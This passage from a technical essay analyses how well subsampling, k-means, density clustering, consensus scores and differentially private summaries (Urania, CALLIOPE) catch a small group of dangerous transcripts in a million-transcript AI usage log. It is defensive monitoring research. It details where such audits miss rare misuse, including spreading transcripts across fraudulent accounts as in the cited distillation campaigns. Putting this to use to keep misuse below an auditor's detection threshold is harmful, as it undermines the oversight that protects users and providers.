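If half the points are on the line and m is 2, a draw is good a quarter of the time. The formula gives 16.01, so 17 draws are enough for 99% confidence. If only 1% of the points are on the line, one draw in 10,000 is good, and the same confidence takes about 46,000 draws. Fischler and Bolles give a shortcut for when good draws are rare. Getting one takes $1/w^m$ draws on average, and three times as many gives 95% confidence.

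The term $w^m$ is slightly too high, because it treats each point as if the user put it back before drawing the next. In fact, every good point in a draw leaves fewer good ones for the rest of it. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, replace it with the exact probability. If g of n points are good, this is

$$\frac{g}{n}\cdot\frac{g-1}{n-1}\cdots\frac{g-m+1}{n-m+1}$$

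Suppose 20 of 100 points lie on an ellipse and each draw takes five points. The chance that all five lie on the ellipse is 0.032% by the approximation and 0.021% by the exact formula. For 99% confidence of getting at least one such draw, the approximation gives about 14,400 draws and the exact formula about 22,400. In simulations of this case, the exact rule recovered about 6% more ellipses than the approximation. According to Schönberger and colleagues, most RANSAC software still uses the approximation, 44 years after the original paper.

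### The sketch-and-validate count

Traganitis and colleagues adapt the argument to clustering. Let q be the probability that a random item lies close to the centre of its own cluster, and v the number of items in a draw. All v items lie far from their centres with probability $(1-q)^v$. Only then does the calculation treat a draw as bad, so R draws are all bad with probability $(1-q)^{vR}$, and

$$R=\frac{\log(1-p)}{v\,\log(1-q)}$$

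With p = 0.95, q = 0.5 and v = 100, R is 0.04. This is less than one draw because the chance that all 100 items lie far from their centres is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so the first draw is practically certain to pass.

But it passes if just one of its 100 items lies near one centre. Traganitis and colleagues start from a much stricter definition of a good draw, under which k-means on the draw must give centres close to those from the full data. One well-placed item can't ensure that for its own cluster, let alone for the others. (RANSAC's rule errs in the other direction here. If all 100 items had to lie near their centres, the auditor would need about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> draws.)

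The same formula applies when drawing coordinates, with q as the share of informative coordinates. If 1% are informative and each draw takes 50, the analyst needs six draws to be 95% confident of including at least one informative coordinate.

The formula is useful if we redefine q as the share of the log that belongs to the dangerous group, which is 0.00005 in the running example. If v is 10,000, then R is 6, so six draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 dangerous transcripts, although a single transcript doesn't make a cluster.

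### Enough members in the same draw

A clustering algorithm can form a cluster only from members that are in the same draw. So the auditor needs the probability that a single draw holds at least m members of the group. The rest of the draw can be anything, which makes this easier than RANSAC's condition. If N is the size of the log and g the size of the group, the probability is

$$P=1-\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{\binom{g}{j}\binom{N-g}{v-j}}{\binom{N}{v}}$$

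The fraction is the chance of drawing exactly j members, and $\binom{g}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose j items from g. The number of draws is then log(1 − p)/log(1 − P), as before.

In the running example, a draw of 10,000, with its average of 0.5 members, has a 39.5% chance of holding at least one but only a 0.0146% chance of holding five or more. To be 95% confident that at least one draw holds five, the auditor needs about 20,600 draws, which contain 206 times as many transcripts as the log. (Pretending that transcripts go back into the log after each pick, as in RANSAC's approximation, gives 0.017% and 17,400 draws, about 15% too few.)

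Larger draws change the result dramatically:

| Transcripts per draw | Chance of five or more of the 50 | Draws for 95% confidence | Transcripts in all draws together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0146% | 20,600 | 206 million |
| 50,000 | 10.4% | 28 | 1.4 million |
| 100,000 | 57% | 4 | 400,000 |
| 174,000 | 95% | 1 | 174,000 |

Small draws do badly because five members of the group must appear in the same draw. Halving the draw from 10,000 to 5,000 makes this about 27 times less likely, but allows only twice as many draws for the same total number of sampled items. If one member is enough, small draws don't have this disadvantage, and six draws of 10,000 do about as well as one draw of 58,200.

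An auditor who has already taken small draws can avoid the penalty by pooling them. Twenty draws of 10,000 contain about 182,000 different transcripts. If the auditor clusters each draw separately, the chance that any draw holds five members of the group is 0.3%. If the auditor combines the draws and clusters once, the chance is 96%, with the same transcripts and the same amount of reading. If the auditor splits the entire log into 100 pieces of 10,000 and clusters each one, the chance that any piece holds five members is below 1.5%, even though every transcript gets clustered.

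The validation draws in sketch and validate don't help, because their items can only join existing clusters. Even 20,600 sketches may not be enough, because the method keeps only one, chosen by its count. RANSAC also keeps one winner, but needs only one good draw because the other points on the line fit that draw and give it a high count. The rare sketch with five dangerous transcripts is likely to win only if those transcripts raise its count. If they don't affect the count, the winner has a 0.0146% chance of containing five, however many sketches are drawn.

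### When to cluster everything

The model that summarises the transcripts has to read each one only once, however many draws include it. After about 1,400 draws of 10,000, the expected number of unread transcripts in the log falls below one, so the auditor has paid for practically all of the reading with 93% of the draws still to come.

The small draws also don't save computation. At 100 transcripts per cluster, one pass of k-means over a draw of 10,000 compares each transcript with 100 centres, which makes a million comparisons. One pass over each of 20,600 draws takes 20.6 billion comparisons, about twice the 10 billion for one pass over the full log. One pass over a single subsample of 174,000 takes about 300 million.

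So the realistic choice is between one large subsample and the whole log. Reading a million short chats costs a few hundred dollars at October 2026 prices, so it is better to cluster them all and remove the 5% risk that the group is missing from the sample. Long agent runs can cost a hundred times as much to read, so leaving out 83% of the log saves a significant amount of money.

The answer also depends on the size of the group. This table keeps the log at a million transcripts, the requirement at five members and the confidence at 95%:

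| Size of the group | Draws of 10,000 needed | Size of one sufficient subsample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 124 million | 697,000 |
| 50 | 20,600 | 174,000 |
| 100 | 872 | 89,200 |
| 200 | 57 | 45,200 |
| 500 | 4 | 18,200 |

For groups of 50 or more, the subsample has to be large enough to contain about nine members of the group on average. For a group of 10, it has to contain 70% of the log, so the auditor may as well read the whole log. Repeated small draws become tolerable for groups of around 200, where the 57 draws needed contain fewer transcripts in total than the log. Even then, a single subsample requires fewer transcripts, as it does in every row of the table.

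### Five members, or more?

Five is a guess at the fewest items an algorithm could group into a cluster, and the number of small draws needed depends heavily on that guess. If the algorithm needs six, the number of draws of 10,000 items rises from 20,600 to about 275,000, while the size of the single subsample rises only from 174,000 to 199,000.

Biologists do the same calculation when they decide how many cells to sequence from a tissue that may contain rare types. *SCOPIT* (Davis, Gao and Navin, 2019) provides a tool for this. The user enters the share of the rarest type, the number of cells required from each type and the number of types that are about equally rare. The last input matters because finding all of ten rare groups is harder than finding one. If a log held ten separate groups of 50, a subsample of 174,000 would give each group a 95% chance of having at least five members in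 the sample, but the chance that all ten groups would is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a subsample of about 231,000.

Biologists often want far more than five members. In an example from *Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing*, sampling about 2,200 cells gives a 90% chance of getting at least 50 from a type that makes up 3% of the tissue. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* considers types with 101 cells among 4.2 million, about half the share of the dangerous group in the running example. It requires 81 cells of each type. An auditor with a requirement that strict would have to read most of the log.

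These calculations only count group members. *Simulating multiple faceted variability in single cell RNA sequencing* calls an earlier count of this kind a theoretical lower bound because it doesn't measure whether a clustering algorithm can tell the group apart from its neighbours. Every figure in the tables above is a theoretical lower bound for the same reason.

### Published bounds on sample size

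Database researchers worked on the problem in the 1990s, when large data sets didn't fit in a computer's memory. Guha, Rastogi and Shim (1998), in *CURE*, cluster a random sample and then assign everything else to the resulting clusters. They assume that the algorithm will probably find a cluster if the sample contains at least a fraction f of its members, and that f can be smaller for dense, well-separated clusters. For a cluster of u items in a data set of N, the chance of falling short is below δ if the sample size s satisfies

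$$s\ge fN+\frac{N}{u}\ln\frac1\delta+\frac{N}{u}\sqrt{\left(\ln\frac1\delta\right)^2+2fu\ln\frac1\delta}$$

The first term is the sample size needed to get the required number on average, and the other two add a margin for unlucky samples. For five of the 50 dangerous transcripts, f is 0.1, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives a sample size of about 285,000. The exact calculation gave 174,000. The formula's answer is higher because it comes from a Chernoff bound, a general inequality that is simple to use but overstates the risk of drawing too few.

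An auditor using CURE would also need to switch off its outlier removal. In their experiments, Guha and colleagues delete clusters of up to five items as outliers when the algorithm is close to its final number of clusters, so a small group would need at least six members in the sample to be kept. They also count the loss of outliers through sampling as an advantage, because they want to describe the large clusters well.

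*Is Simple Uniform Sampling Effective for Center-Based Clustering with Outliers* (2021) gives two simpler bounds. The first is that a sample of size (1/τ) ln(1/η) is enough to include at least one member of a group with share τ, with failure probability η. In the running example that is 59,900, close to the exact 58,200. The second bound is a sample size that keeps the number of group members in the sample close to the number expected from the group's share. If the allowed error is 50% either way, this size is 885,000, or 89% of the log.

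Other results guarantee something about the clustering itself, usually that the total distance (plain or squared) from items to their cluster centers is close to the lowest possible. These guarantees also depend on the size of the smallest cluster. *The Power of Uniform Sampling for k-Median* (Huang, Jiang and Lou, 2023) studies k-median, which is like k-means but uses plain distances instead of squared ones. It measures how unequal the clusters are by β, the size of the smallest cluster in the best solution divided by the average cluster size. It proves that any method with a reasonable guarantee must examine a number of items that grows at least in proportion to 1/β. In its hardest case, one item lies far from a tight group, and a random sample will usually miss that item.

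They also prove that a random sample is enough if its size is about $k^2/(\beta\varepsilon^3)$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε is the allowed relative error in the cost. In the running example, with 10,000 clusters of 100 on average, a cluster of 50 would make β 0.5. Then $k^2/\beta$ alone is 200 million, or 200 times the size of the log. With 1,000 clusters, the same cluster of 50 would make β 0.05, and $k^2/\beta$ is still 20 million. Smaller samples may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at this scale.

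Huang and colleagues have to forbid solutions with very small clusters on the sample to get their guarantee. They prove that without this rule, the best solution on the sample can be poor for the full data, even when the real clusters are similar in size. The rule is sensible for approximating the clustering objective but bad for an auditor, because the forbidden clusters might include the dangerous one.

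*Coresets for k-Means* (Carmel and Krauthgamer, 2026) extends this kind of result to k-means. Its guarantee also covers only data in which no cluster is too small, because a small cluster is "likely to be completely missed by the sample". Carmel and Krauthgamer add that analysts routinely treat a very small fraction of points as outliers anyway.

In their experiments, samples of 200 to 1,000 points from data sets of up to 2.45 million estimated the clustering cost about as well as more elaborate sampling methods did. This is good evidence that random sampling can estimate the cost, but a small group barely changes that cost. Suppose the average squared distance from a transcript to its centre is 1, so that the total for the log is a million. If the clustering has no centre for the dangerous group, and its 50 members lie at a squared distance of 100 from the nearest one, they add about 5,000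 to the total. This is a 0.5% increase, which is within the error that a 1% guarantee allows.

Counting the clusters won't reveal the loss either. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* (2024) considers a subsample that misses one of k clusters entirely. An algorithm set to produce k clusters still does so, by dividing the remaining items differently.

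### Fifty transcripts from one account, or from fifty

All the figures so far assume that the auditor draws individual transcripts with equal probability, so it makes no difference who produced them. A group of 50 transcripts has the same 0.0146% chance of putting five members in a draw of 10,000 whether the transcripts came from one account or from 50.

It makes a large difference if the auditor draws accounts and takes all of their transcripts. A group from one account then arrives complete or not at all. The table shows what happens when each draw takes 1% of the accounts, assuming that the log has many accounts:

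| Source of the 50 transcripts | Chance of five or more in one draw | Draws for 95% confidence | Share of accounts for 95% in one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account with 50 | 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 5 accounts with 10 each | 4.9% | 60 | 45% |
| 10 accounts with 5 each | 9.6% | 30 | 26% |
| 50 accounts with 1 each | 0.0146% | 20,600 | 17% |

Drawing accounts instead of transcripts makes repeated small draws far more effective when a few accounts produced the whole group, because each account drawn brings in all its transcripts together. But it makes a single large draw less reliable. A subsample of 17% of the transcripts has a 95% chance of containing five members however the group is spread across accounts. If one account produced the whole group, a subsample of 17% of the accounts has only a 17% chance of including it. An auditor who doesn't know how the group is spread should therefore draw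 transcripts.

Accounts are also an imperfect guide to who is behind the transcripts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI companies to copy Claude's abilities, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of around 670 per account. These campaigns were far too large for a sample to miss, but a smaller operation could also spread its transcripts across fraudulent accounts, with one in each of 50. That is the case in the table that is hardest for small draws to detect.

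Some analysts keep only one transcript per account so that heavy users don't dominate the results. This reduces a group from a single account to one transcript, so no number of draws will produce a cluster. Such a group can also be missed if the log itself was built from a sample of accounts. If the log covers 10% of accounts, a lone offender has a 90% chance of being absent from it, and then even clustering the whole log won't find them.

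Similar transcripts can also come from the same time or place, as when a faulty software release affects one customer for an afternoon. Davis and colleagues raise the equivalent problem for tumours, whose cell populations can differ between regions. Their formula gives the number of cells to sample, but they knew of no simple way to calculate the number of regions. An auditor who samples by day or by customer likewise has no simple way to calculate how many days or customers to include, and would need to know how bursts of bad behaviour are distributed before putting a confidence level on the result.

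## Will a small group survive the clustering and the scoring?

Even if the draw contains enough dangerous transcripts to form a cluster, the clustering may put them in a large harmless one, and the scoring may pick a different draw. Some pipelines also delete small clusters to protect users' privacy.

### When k-means gives a small group its own centre

In the k-means clustering with the smallest sum of squared distances J, a small group has its own centre only if placing that centre anywhere else would reduce J by less. The threshold for a group to keep its own centre therefore comes from comparing these two reductions.

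Take a harmless cluster of $n_b$ transcripts, and a dangerous group of $n_r$ transcripts whose average lies at distance D from the centre of that cluster. If the two share one centre, giving the group its own reduces J by

$$\frac{n_b\,n_r}{n_b+n_r}\,D^2$$

which is close to $n_rD^2$ when the group is much smaller than the cluster.

The alternative is to leave the group where it is and use the spare centre to cut the harmless cluster in two. Suppose the cluster is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s along its widest direction. A cut through the middle gives two halves whose averages lie about 0.8s on either side of the old centre, and J falls by

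$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,n_b\,s^2\approx 0.64\,n_b\,s^2$$

The group gets the centre if the first saving is larger, which means

$$\frac{D}{s}>\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\left(1+\frac{n_b}{n_r}\right)}$$

For 50 dangerous transcripts beside a harmless cluster of 10,000, the threshold is 11.3. If the group lies only 10 standard deviations away, separating it saves about 4,980s², while cutting the harmless cluster in two saves about 6,370s². The best clustering then has two clusters about household chemistry, say, and the dangerous transcripts are inside one of them. (If the group lies along the widest direction, one of the two halves is already closer to it, and the threshold rises to about 12.)

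A distance of 11.3s may not be possible. Many embedding models scale every vector to length 1, so no two vectors can be more than 2 apart. If the average squared distance from a transcript to its centre is 0.5, and the widest direction accounts for a tenth of that, then s is 0.22 and the group would have to be 2.5 away.

The threshold falls quickly as the clusters get smaller:

| What the auditor clusters | Group members | Size of harmless cluster | D/s needed |
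|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, 100 clusters | 50 | 10,000 | 11.3 |
| Full log, 1,000 clusters | 50 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| Full log, 10,000 clusters | 50 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Subsample of 174,000, 1,740 clusters | 9 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Draw of 10,000 with five members, 100 clusters | 5 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Draw of 10,000 with one member, 100 clusters | 1 | 100 | 8.0 |

The last three rows show a drawback of subsampling that the sampling arithmetic doesn't account for. At a constant 100 transcripts per cluster, a smaller sample contains fewer members of the group, but the clusters competing with it stay the same size. An auditor who clusters a subsample should therefore use as many clusters as they would for the full log. With 10,000 clusters in the subsample of 174,000, the threshold returns to 1.4.

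At a distance of only 1.4s, some harmless transcripts will end up in the dangerous group's cluster. The boundary lies halfway between the two centres, so if the harmless cluster is equally wide in the group's direction, about a quarter of its transcripts fall on the dangerous group's side. The cluster would then hold the 50 dangerous transcripts and around 25 harmless ones, which is probably still good enough for an accurate title. The formula also assumes that the best alternative use of the centre is in the neighbouring cluster. Using it in a larger or more spread-out cluster elsewhere in the log could give a bigger saving, which would raise the threshold.

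Very fine clustering of the full log can keep a group of 50, but someone then has to read 10,000 titles, which takes about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A hierarchy like Clio's shortens the reading, but a heading that covers 40 clusters may not mention the one that matters.

### The uniform effect

K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which is known as the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits Xiong and colleagues (2006) with pointing it out. The paper describes how the centre of a small cluster gradually moves into the region of a large one, so that the clustering represents the small cluster's members poorly.

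The effect doesn't require extreme differences in size. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) tested k-means on 3,000 points in a plane, in three visibly separate groups of 2,000, 500 and 500. K-means put only 73% of the points in the correct cluster, and the about 820 points it misplaced outnumber either small group. Four methods that use a different kind of distance got every point right, so the data were sufficient to separate the groups.

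A simulation in *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) divides 200 items, each with 1,000 coordinates, into three clusters and varies how equal the cluster sizes are. K-means made fewer errors as the sizes became more equal. Even with equal sizes, it recovered the clusters perfectly in no more than half of the runs, so imbalance caused only some of its errors. Another method, which first normalises each item's row of data, made no errors unless the smallest cluster was tiny.

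*Small Is Not Dead* (2026) reports how evenly k-means divides real data. Its measure of imbalance is

$$k\sum_j\left(\frac{n_j}{n}\right)^2$$

where $n_j$ is the size of cluster j. This equals 1 when all clusters are the same size. On six data sets, with 256 to 4,096 clusters for most of them, it ranged from 1.17 to 2.20. For clusters that average 100 items, that corresponds to a standard deviation of between 41 and 110 items. By comparison, if a log had 10,000 real groups and one of them held 10% of the transcripts, a clustering that matched the groups exactly would score at least 100. The figures don't show how unequal the real groups in the six data sets were, so they are weaker evidence of merging than the synthetic test. They do suggest that k-means would cut a topic with 100,000 transcripts into many pieces.

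The same paper compares two rules for reviving clusters, one based on counts and one on distances. On the KDD Cup 99 data with 4,096 clusters, the imbalance was almost the same under both rules (1.75 against 1.76), but the average error of the worst-fitting 0.1% of points was 14,200 with the count rule and 2,480 with the distance rule. On census data the two rules performed about the same. A small, distant group without a centre would be among those worst-fitting points, and the imbalance doesn't measure their error because it depends only on cluster sizes.

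The starting centres matter too, because Lloyd's procedure often stops before it reaches the best placement. If the analyst picks 10,000 starting centres at random from the million transcripts, there is a 39% chance that at least one is in the dangerous group. A common alternative, k-means++, is clearly better for a distant group, because it picks each new centre with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If the dangerous transcripts are ten times as far from the nearest centre as a typical transcript, each pick has about a 0.5% chance of landing among them. The chance that at least one does is then 39% over 100 picks and 99% over 1,000.

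*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) recommends starting with many more clusters than there are groups, then merging them. In its example, k-means with three clusters fails on three groups of different sizes, but using six clusters avoids the uniform effect. It also mentions a suggestion to start with a quarter as many clusters as items. For the log, that would mean 250,000 clusters averaging four transcripts each, so the result would depend on the merging step, which could lose the small group again.

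A very small cluster can also be just an outlier. By the formula above, k-means gives a single stray transcript its own centre if it lies 80 standard deviations from a cluster of 10,000. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) studies k-means on data that can contain such extremes, and calls a cluster meaningful if its centre is close to one that k-means would find with unlimited data. If the clusters are roughly balanced, all of them are meaningful. If some are moderately unbalanced, the rest are meaningful once the analyst discards those. If even one is extremely unbalanced, possibly none are meaningful. Discarding unbalanced clusters makes sense when estimating the main structure of the data, but an auditor who does this could discard the dangerous group.

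### Density-based clustering and its minimum size

Density-based clustering doesn't divide the data among a fixed number of centres. Fifty transcripts that lie close together and far from everything else form a cluster whether the nearest other cluster has 100 members or 100,000. On the full log, this makes it better than k-means for finding a small, tight group.

Subsampling removes the advantage, because these algorithms require a minimum number of items to form a cluster. If the minimum is five, a 10% subsample has a 43% chance of containing too few of the 50 dangerous transcripts, and a 1% subsample almost always contains too few. When that happens, the algorithm labels the dangerous transcripts as noise, however similar they are to each other. If the minimum is ten, the auditor would need to sample about 29% of the log for a 95% chance of including enough of them.

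Lowering the minimum cluster size to two would give a draw of 10,000 a 9% chance of containing enough of the group to form a cluster, but any two similar transcripts could then form one too. The auditor could instead read the transcripts labeled as noise. If a tenth of the draw is noise, the auditor would have to read 1,000 transcripts per draw and would find an average of one dangerous transcript for every 2,000 read.

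*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) shows how much the minimum cluster size can matter even without subsampling. The study clustered its participants by how they oversaw an AI agent's handling of private information. As the researchers raised the minimum from 10 to 30, the number of clusters fell from nine to four. Two of the original clusters, each a distinct pattern of behaviour, became noise. The researchers think the members of these clusters had varied reasons for not protecting their privacy, which made them less alike. A loose group is therefore more likely to be lost than a tight one of the same size. Changing the other main setting, the number of neighbours an item needs to count as dense, had much less effect on the clusters, though it raised the number of noise points from 4 to 41.

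### What the consensus score can register

Sketch and validate keeps the draw in which the most items stay in their cluster. This would help an auditor only if recovering the dangerous group noticeably increased the number of items that stay.

A draw of 10,000 contains half a dangerous transcript on average, so on average the group can change the count by at most 0.5, or 0.00005 as a share of the draw. Suppose that 95% of transcripts keep their cluster, each independently of the others. The standard deviation of the share is then

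$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0022$$

or about 22 transcripts. The chance variation is 44 times larger than the effect of the group. In practice it is probably larger still, because moving one centre can make many transcripts near a boundary switch together.

Larger draws don't solve this. Even a sketch of a million transcripts would have a standard deviation more than four times the group's share. The two would be equal at 19 million transcripts, 19 times the size of the log.

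A draw that happens to contain five dangerous transcripts scores only slightly better, because recovering them adds at most five to the count, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The auditor needs 20,600 draws for a 95% chance of at least one such draw. With that many, the probability that the winning draw contains five dangerous transcripts is roughly 0.04%, compared with 0.015% for a draw picked at random.

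Even that overstates the group's effect, because it assumes that losing the group lowers the score. If k-means puts all five dangerous transcripts in a household chemistry cluster and they stay there, they add five to the count, just as they would in a cluster of their own. Choosing the draw with the highest score is therefore about as likely to keep the group as choosing a draw at random.

### Can the choice favour draws without the group?

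Whether a small group survives depends on how distinct it is. If it is far from everything else, giving it a centre can raise the score slightly, because that centre would otherwise have split a large cluster in two. Transcripts near such a split easily switch clusters.

If the group is only moderately distinct, the score can fall. A draw with five dangerous transcripts has ten times the expected number, and the validation draw will usually contain none or one. Suppose the five lie at 6 on a line and have their own centre. A large harmless cluster has its centre at 0 and includes three transcripts at 2.8. The validation draw adds five harmless transcripts at 3.2, which join the small cluster because they are closer to 6 than to 0. This moves the small cluster's centre to 4.6. The three transcripts at 2.8 are now closer to that centre and switch to it, which lowers the count by three. Without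 the dangerous transcripts, there would have been no centre at 6, and the three would have stayed in the large cluster.

The density version of sketch and validate has a built-in preference of this kind, which works slightly against the draws the auditor wants. It favors a draw whose density barely changes when more data is added. In a lucky draw, the density at the dangerous group is about ten times too high, and adding the validation draw lowers it. The resulting penalty is tiny because the group makes up only 0.05% of the lucky draw.

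The score based on cluster separation can help a small group survive, but only if k-means gives the group its own centre. Traganitis and colleagues add up the separation of every pair of clusters without weighting by size, so a cluster of five counts as much as a cluster of 5,000. This can matter when there are few clusters. Suppose there are five clusters and every pair has a separation of 4, which reduces the count by 1.2%. If one centre moves to a tight, distant group and raises its separations to 100, the reduction shrinks to 0.1%. The gain is about five times the chance variation in the count. However, with five clusters of about 2,000 transcripts each, a group of five would have to be 16 standard deviations away before k-means gave it a centre.

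With 100 clusters, k-means is more likely to isolate the group, but the score is then almost the same as the plain count. If every pair again has a separation of 4, even perfect separation could add at most a quarter of a transcript to the score, compared with a chance variation of 22.

Ranking the draws by separation alone, without the count, would favor draws with clusters of near-identical transcripts, such as automated test messages, because separation divides by the variance within clusters. Dangerous transcripts that differ in wording would score lower. Scoring each cluster separately avoids some of these problems, because a large cluster then can't hide a small one.

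### Privacy rules that remove small clusters

In research runs, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is not enough to protect privacy, citing *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. The stronger alternative is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the output. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets A and B that differ by one record and any set E of possible outputs,

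$$\Pr[M(A)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B)\in E]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually requires more random noise.

Google's *Urania* applies this to analysing chat logs. A private version of k-means adds noise to the cluster centres, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For the remaining clusters, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes a title for each cluster from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

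The researchers tested it on a public collection of a million chats. Topic coverage here is the share of topics in the non-private summaries that the private ones also captured:

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Final clusters | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No privacy | Not given | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | About 3,700 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | About 3,300 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | Not given | 0.271 |
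| 2 | 1 | About 300 | 0.078 |

Between the second and third rows, the number of clusters falls by 11% but coverage falls by 36%. The researchers suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, but they can't tell which from their evaluation. They mainly blame their version of private k-means, which places some centres so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them.

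A reader of the output might not notice the loss. When language models compared the two kinds of summary, they preferred the private ones 62 to 70% of the time. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private title was about Russian language support, while the private title was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list.

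Rare keywords have trouble getting onto such a list, because the system keeps a keyword only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. The formula in *Urania* gives the following thresholds if each conversation contributes five keywords and δ is one in a million:

| ε | Threshold | Chance of keeping a keyword found in 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 66 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 541 | 0.002% |

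At an ε of 1, a word that appears in all 50 dangerous transcripts and nowhere else would almost certainly be dropped. At an ε of 10, it would pass this step, but a language model then cuts several thousand keywords down to 200 and is instructed to favour common ones if necessary.

Cohen and colleagues designed CALLIOPE partly because *Urania* can't produce a reasonable number of clusters under strict privacy. CALLIOPE does better because it doesn't use private k-means, but it has the same kind of keyword threshold. It also prompts the model to "focus only on the largest distinct clusters" and not to create a category for everything else. If no keywords pass the threshold, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so an auditor could receive a sensible list of topics that isn't based on the log at all.

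Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) also find in *SHIP* that private methods miss rare categories. They asked a language model to write reports from each system's output and compared the reports' statements with the truth. With an ε of 1 on 10,000 synthetic chats, the statements based on *Urania* were 65% correct but covered only 18% of the true findings. Their own system fills the gaps with categories that a model rates as likely, and it covered 84 to 89% of the findings on a set of real chats. That works for questions the analyst has chosen in advance. A model is less likely to suggest a behaviour nobody has thought of, and Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unexpected patterns to future work.

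Google has since used *Urania* on its own traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. It reports 831 clusters. As extra protection, clusters with fewer than 50 conversations were excluded, so a group of 49 would not appear even if the clustering isolated it perfectly.

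Their privacy guarantee also limits how reliably any algorithm could reveal a small group. The total ε for all the published statistics is at most 0.04, with δ = 0. Adding one conversation can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{0.04}$, and adding 50 can multiply it by at most $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. If an alarm based on these statistics goes off 1% of the time when there is no dangerous group, it can go off at most 7.4% of the time when there is a group of 50. That limit is reasonable for a study of how people edit pictures, but an outside auditor who saw only those statistics could never certify that there was no group that small.

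## Does agreement between subsamples show that clusters are real?

If many random draws from a log produce nearly the same clusters, the clusters seem unlikely to be accidents of sampling. Statisticians call this the stability principle: a good clustering should reappear when the analyst clusters new data from the same source. The principle is attractive because it applies to any algorithm and nobody has to define a good clustering first (von Luxburg, 2010, *Clustering stability*). Analysts mostly use it to choose the number of clusters, k, by trying several values and keeping the one whose clusterings agree best.

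Agreement between subsamples can mislead an auditor, because different subsamples can produce the same clusters even when those clusters match no real group or leave a real group out.

The basic measure is instability, the average distance between the clusterings of two random samples:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(k,n)=\mathbb{E}\left[d\left(C_k(S),\,C_k(S')\right)\right]$$

Here S and S′ are samples of n items, and $C_k(S)$ is the clustering of S into k clusters. A common choice for the distance d is the share of items on which two clusterings disagree, after matching their clusters to make that share as small as possible. If one clustering of five items is {1, 2, 5} and {9, 10}, and another is {1, 2} and {5, 9, 10}, they disagree only on the item at 5, so the distance is 0.2.

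Two samples rarely contain the same items, so the analyst either compares their clusterings on the items they share or assigns each sample's items to the nearest cluster centres of the other. In the running example, two 1% draws from the log share about 100 transcripts, and only about one pair of draws in 200 shares any of the 50 dangerous transcripts.

Von Luxburg also describes a trade-off in sample size that is hard to quantify in practice. Samples that are too small can destroy the structure the analyst is looking for, while samples that contain almost the whole data set make any algorithm look stable.

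### The consensus matrix

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, turned the principle into a method for finding subtypes of disease in gene data. It clusters many random draws and records how often each pair of items ends up together. Let $I^{(h)}(i,j)$ be 1 if draw h contains both item i and item j, and let $M^{(h)}(i,j)$ be 1 if the algorithm also puts them in the same cluster. Otherwise each is 0. The consensus index of the pair is

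$$M(i,j)=\frac{\sum_h M^{(h)}(i,j)}{\sum_h I^{(h)}(i,j)}$$

If two items appear together in 320 draws and share a cluster in 304 of them, their consensus index is 0.95. The consensus matrix holds this index for every pair. If the draws agree perfectly, the matrix contains only 0s and 1s. A value in between means that the algorithm clustered the pair together in only some of the draws that included both items.

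Monti and colleagues drew 80% of the items each time and usually made 500 draws. Their gene data sets had 38 to 248 samples, and the smallest group in their simulated data had 5 members out of 60, so a draw contained four of the five on average. The numbers are very different for 1% draws from a log of a million transcripts:

| | 80% draws | 1% draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one draw contains a given pair | 64% | 0.01% |
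| Average joint appearances of a pair in 500 draws | 320 | 0.05 |
| Draws needed for an average of 320 joint appearances | 500 | 3.2 million |
| Average number of the 50 dangerous transcripts in a draw | 40 | 0.5 |

If each draw takes 1% of the data, a given pair appears together once in 10,000 draws on average. After 500 draws, about 95% of the matrix is blank. Of the filled entries, 98% come from a single draw, so they can only be 0 or 1. Since a matrix of 0s and 1s counts as perfect agreement, an auditor who ignored the blanks would get a nearly perfect score from any log and any clustering algorithm.

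The auditor could fill the blanks by assigning every transcript in the log to the nearest centre from each draw. But those centres come from draws with half a dangerous transcript on average, so k-means will almost never have given the group its own centre. If the 50 lie close together, they will join the same harmless cluster in most draws. Their index with each other will be close to 1, and so will their index with many harmless transcripts. (The 50 would also stay together when different draws divide the harmless cluster differently, which might give them away. But finding them would mean searching 500 billion pairs, and the distances between the embeddings already show how close together they are.)

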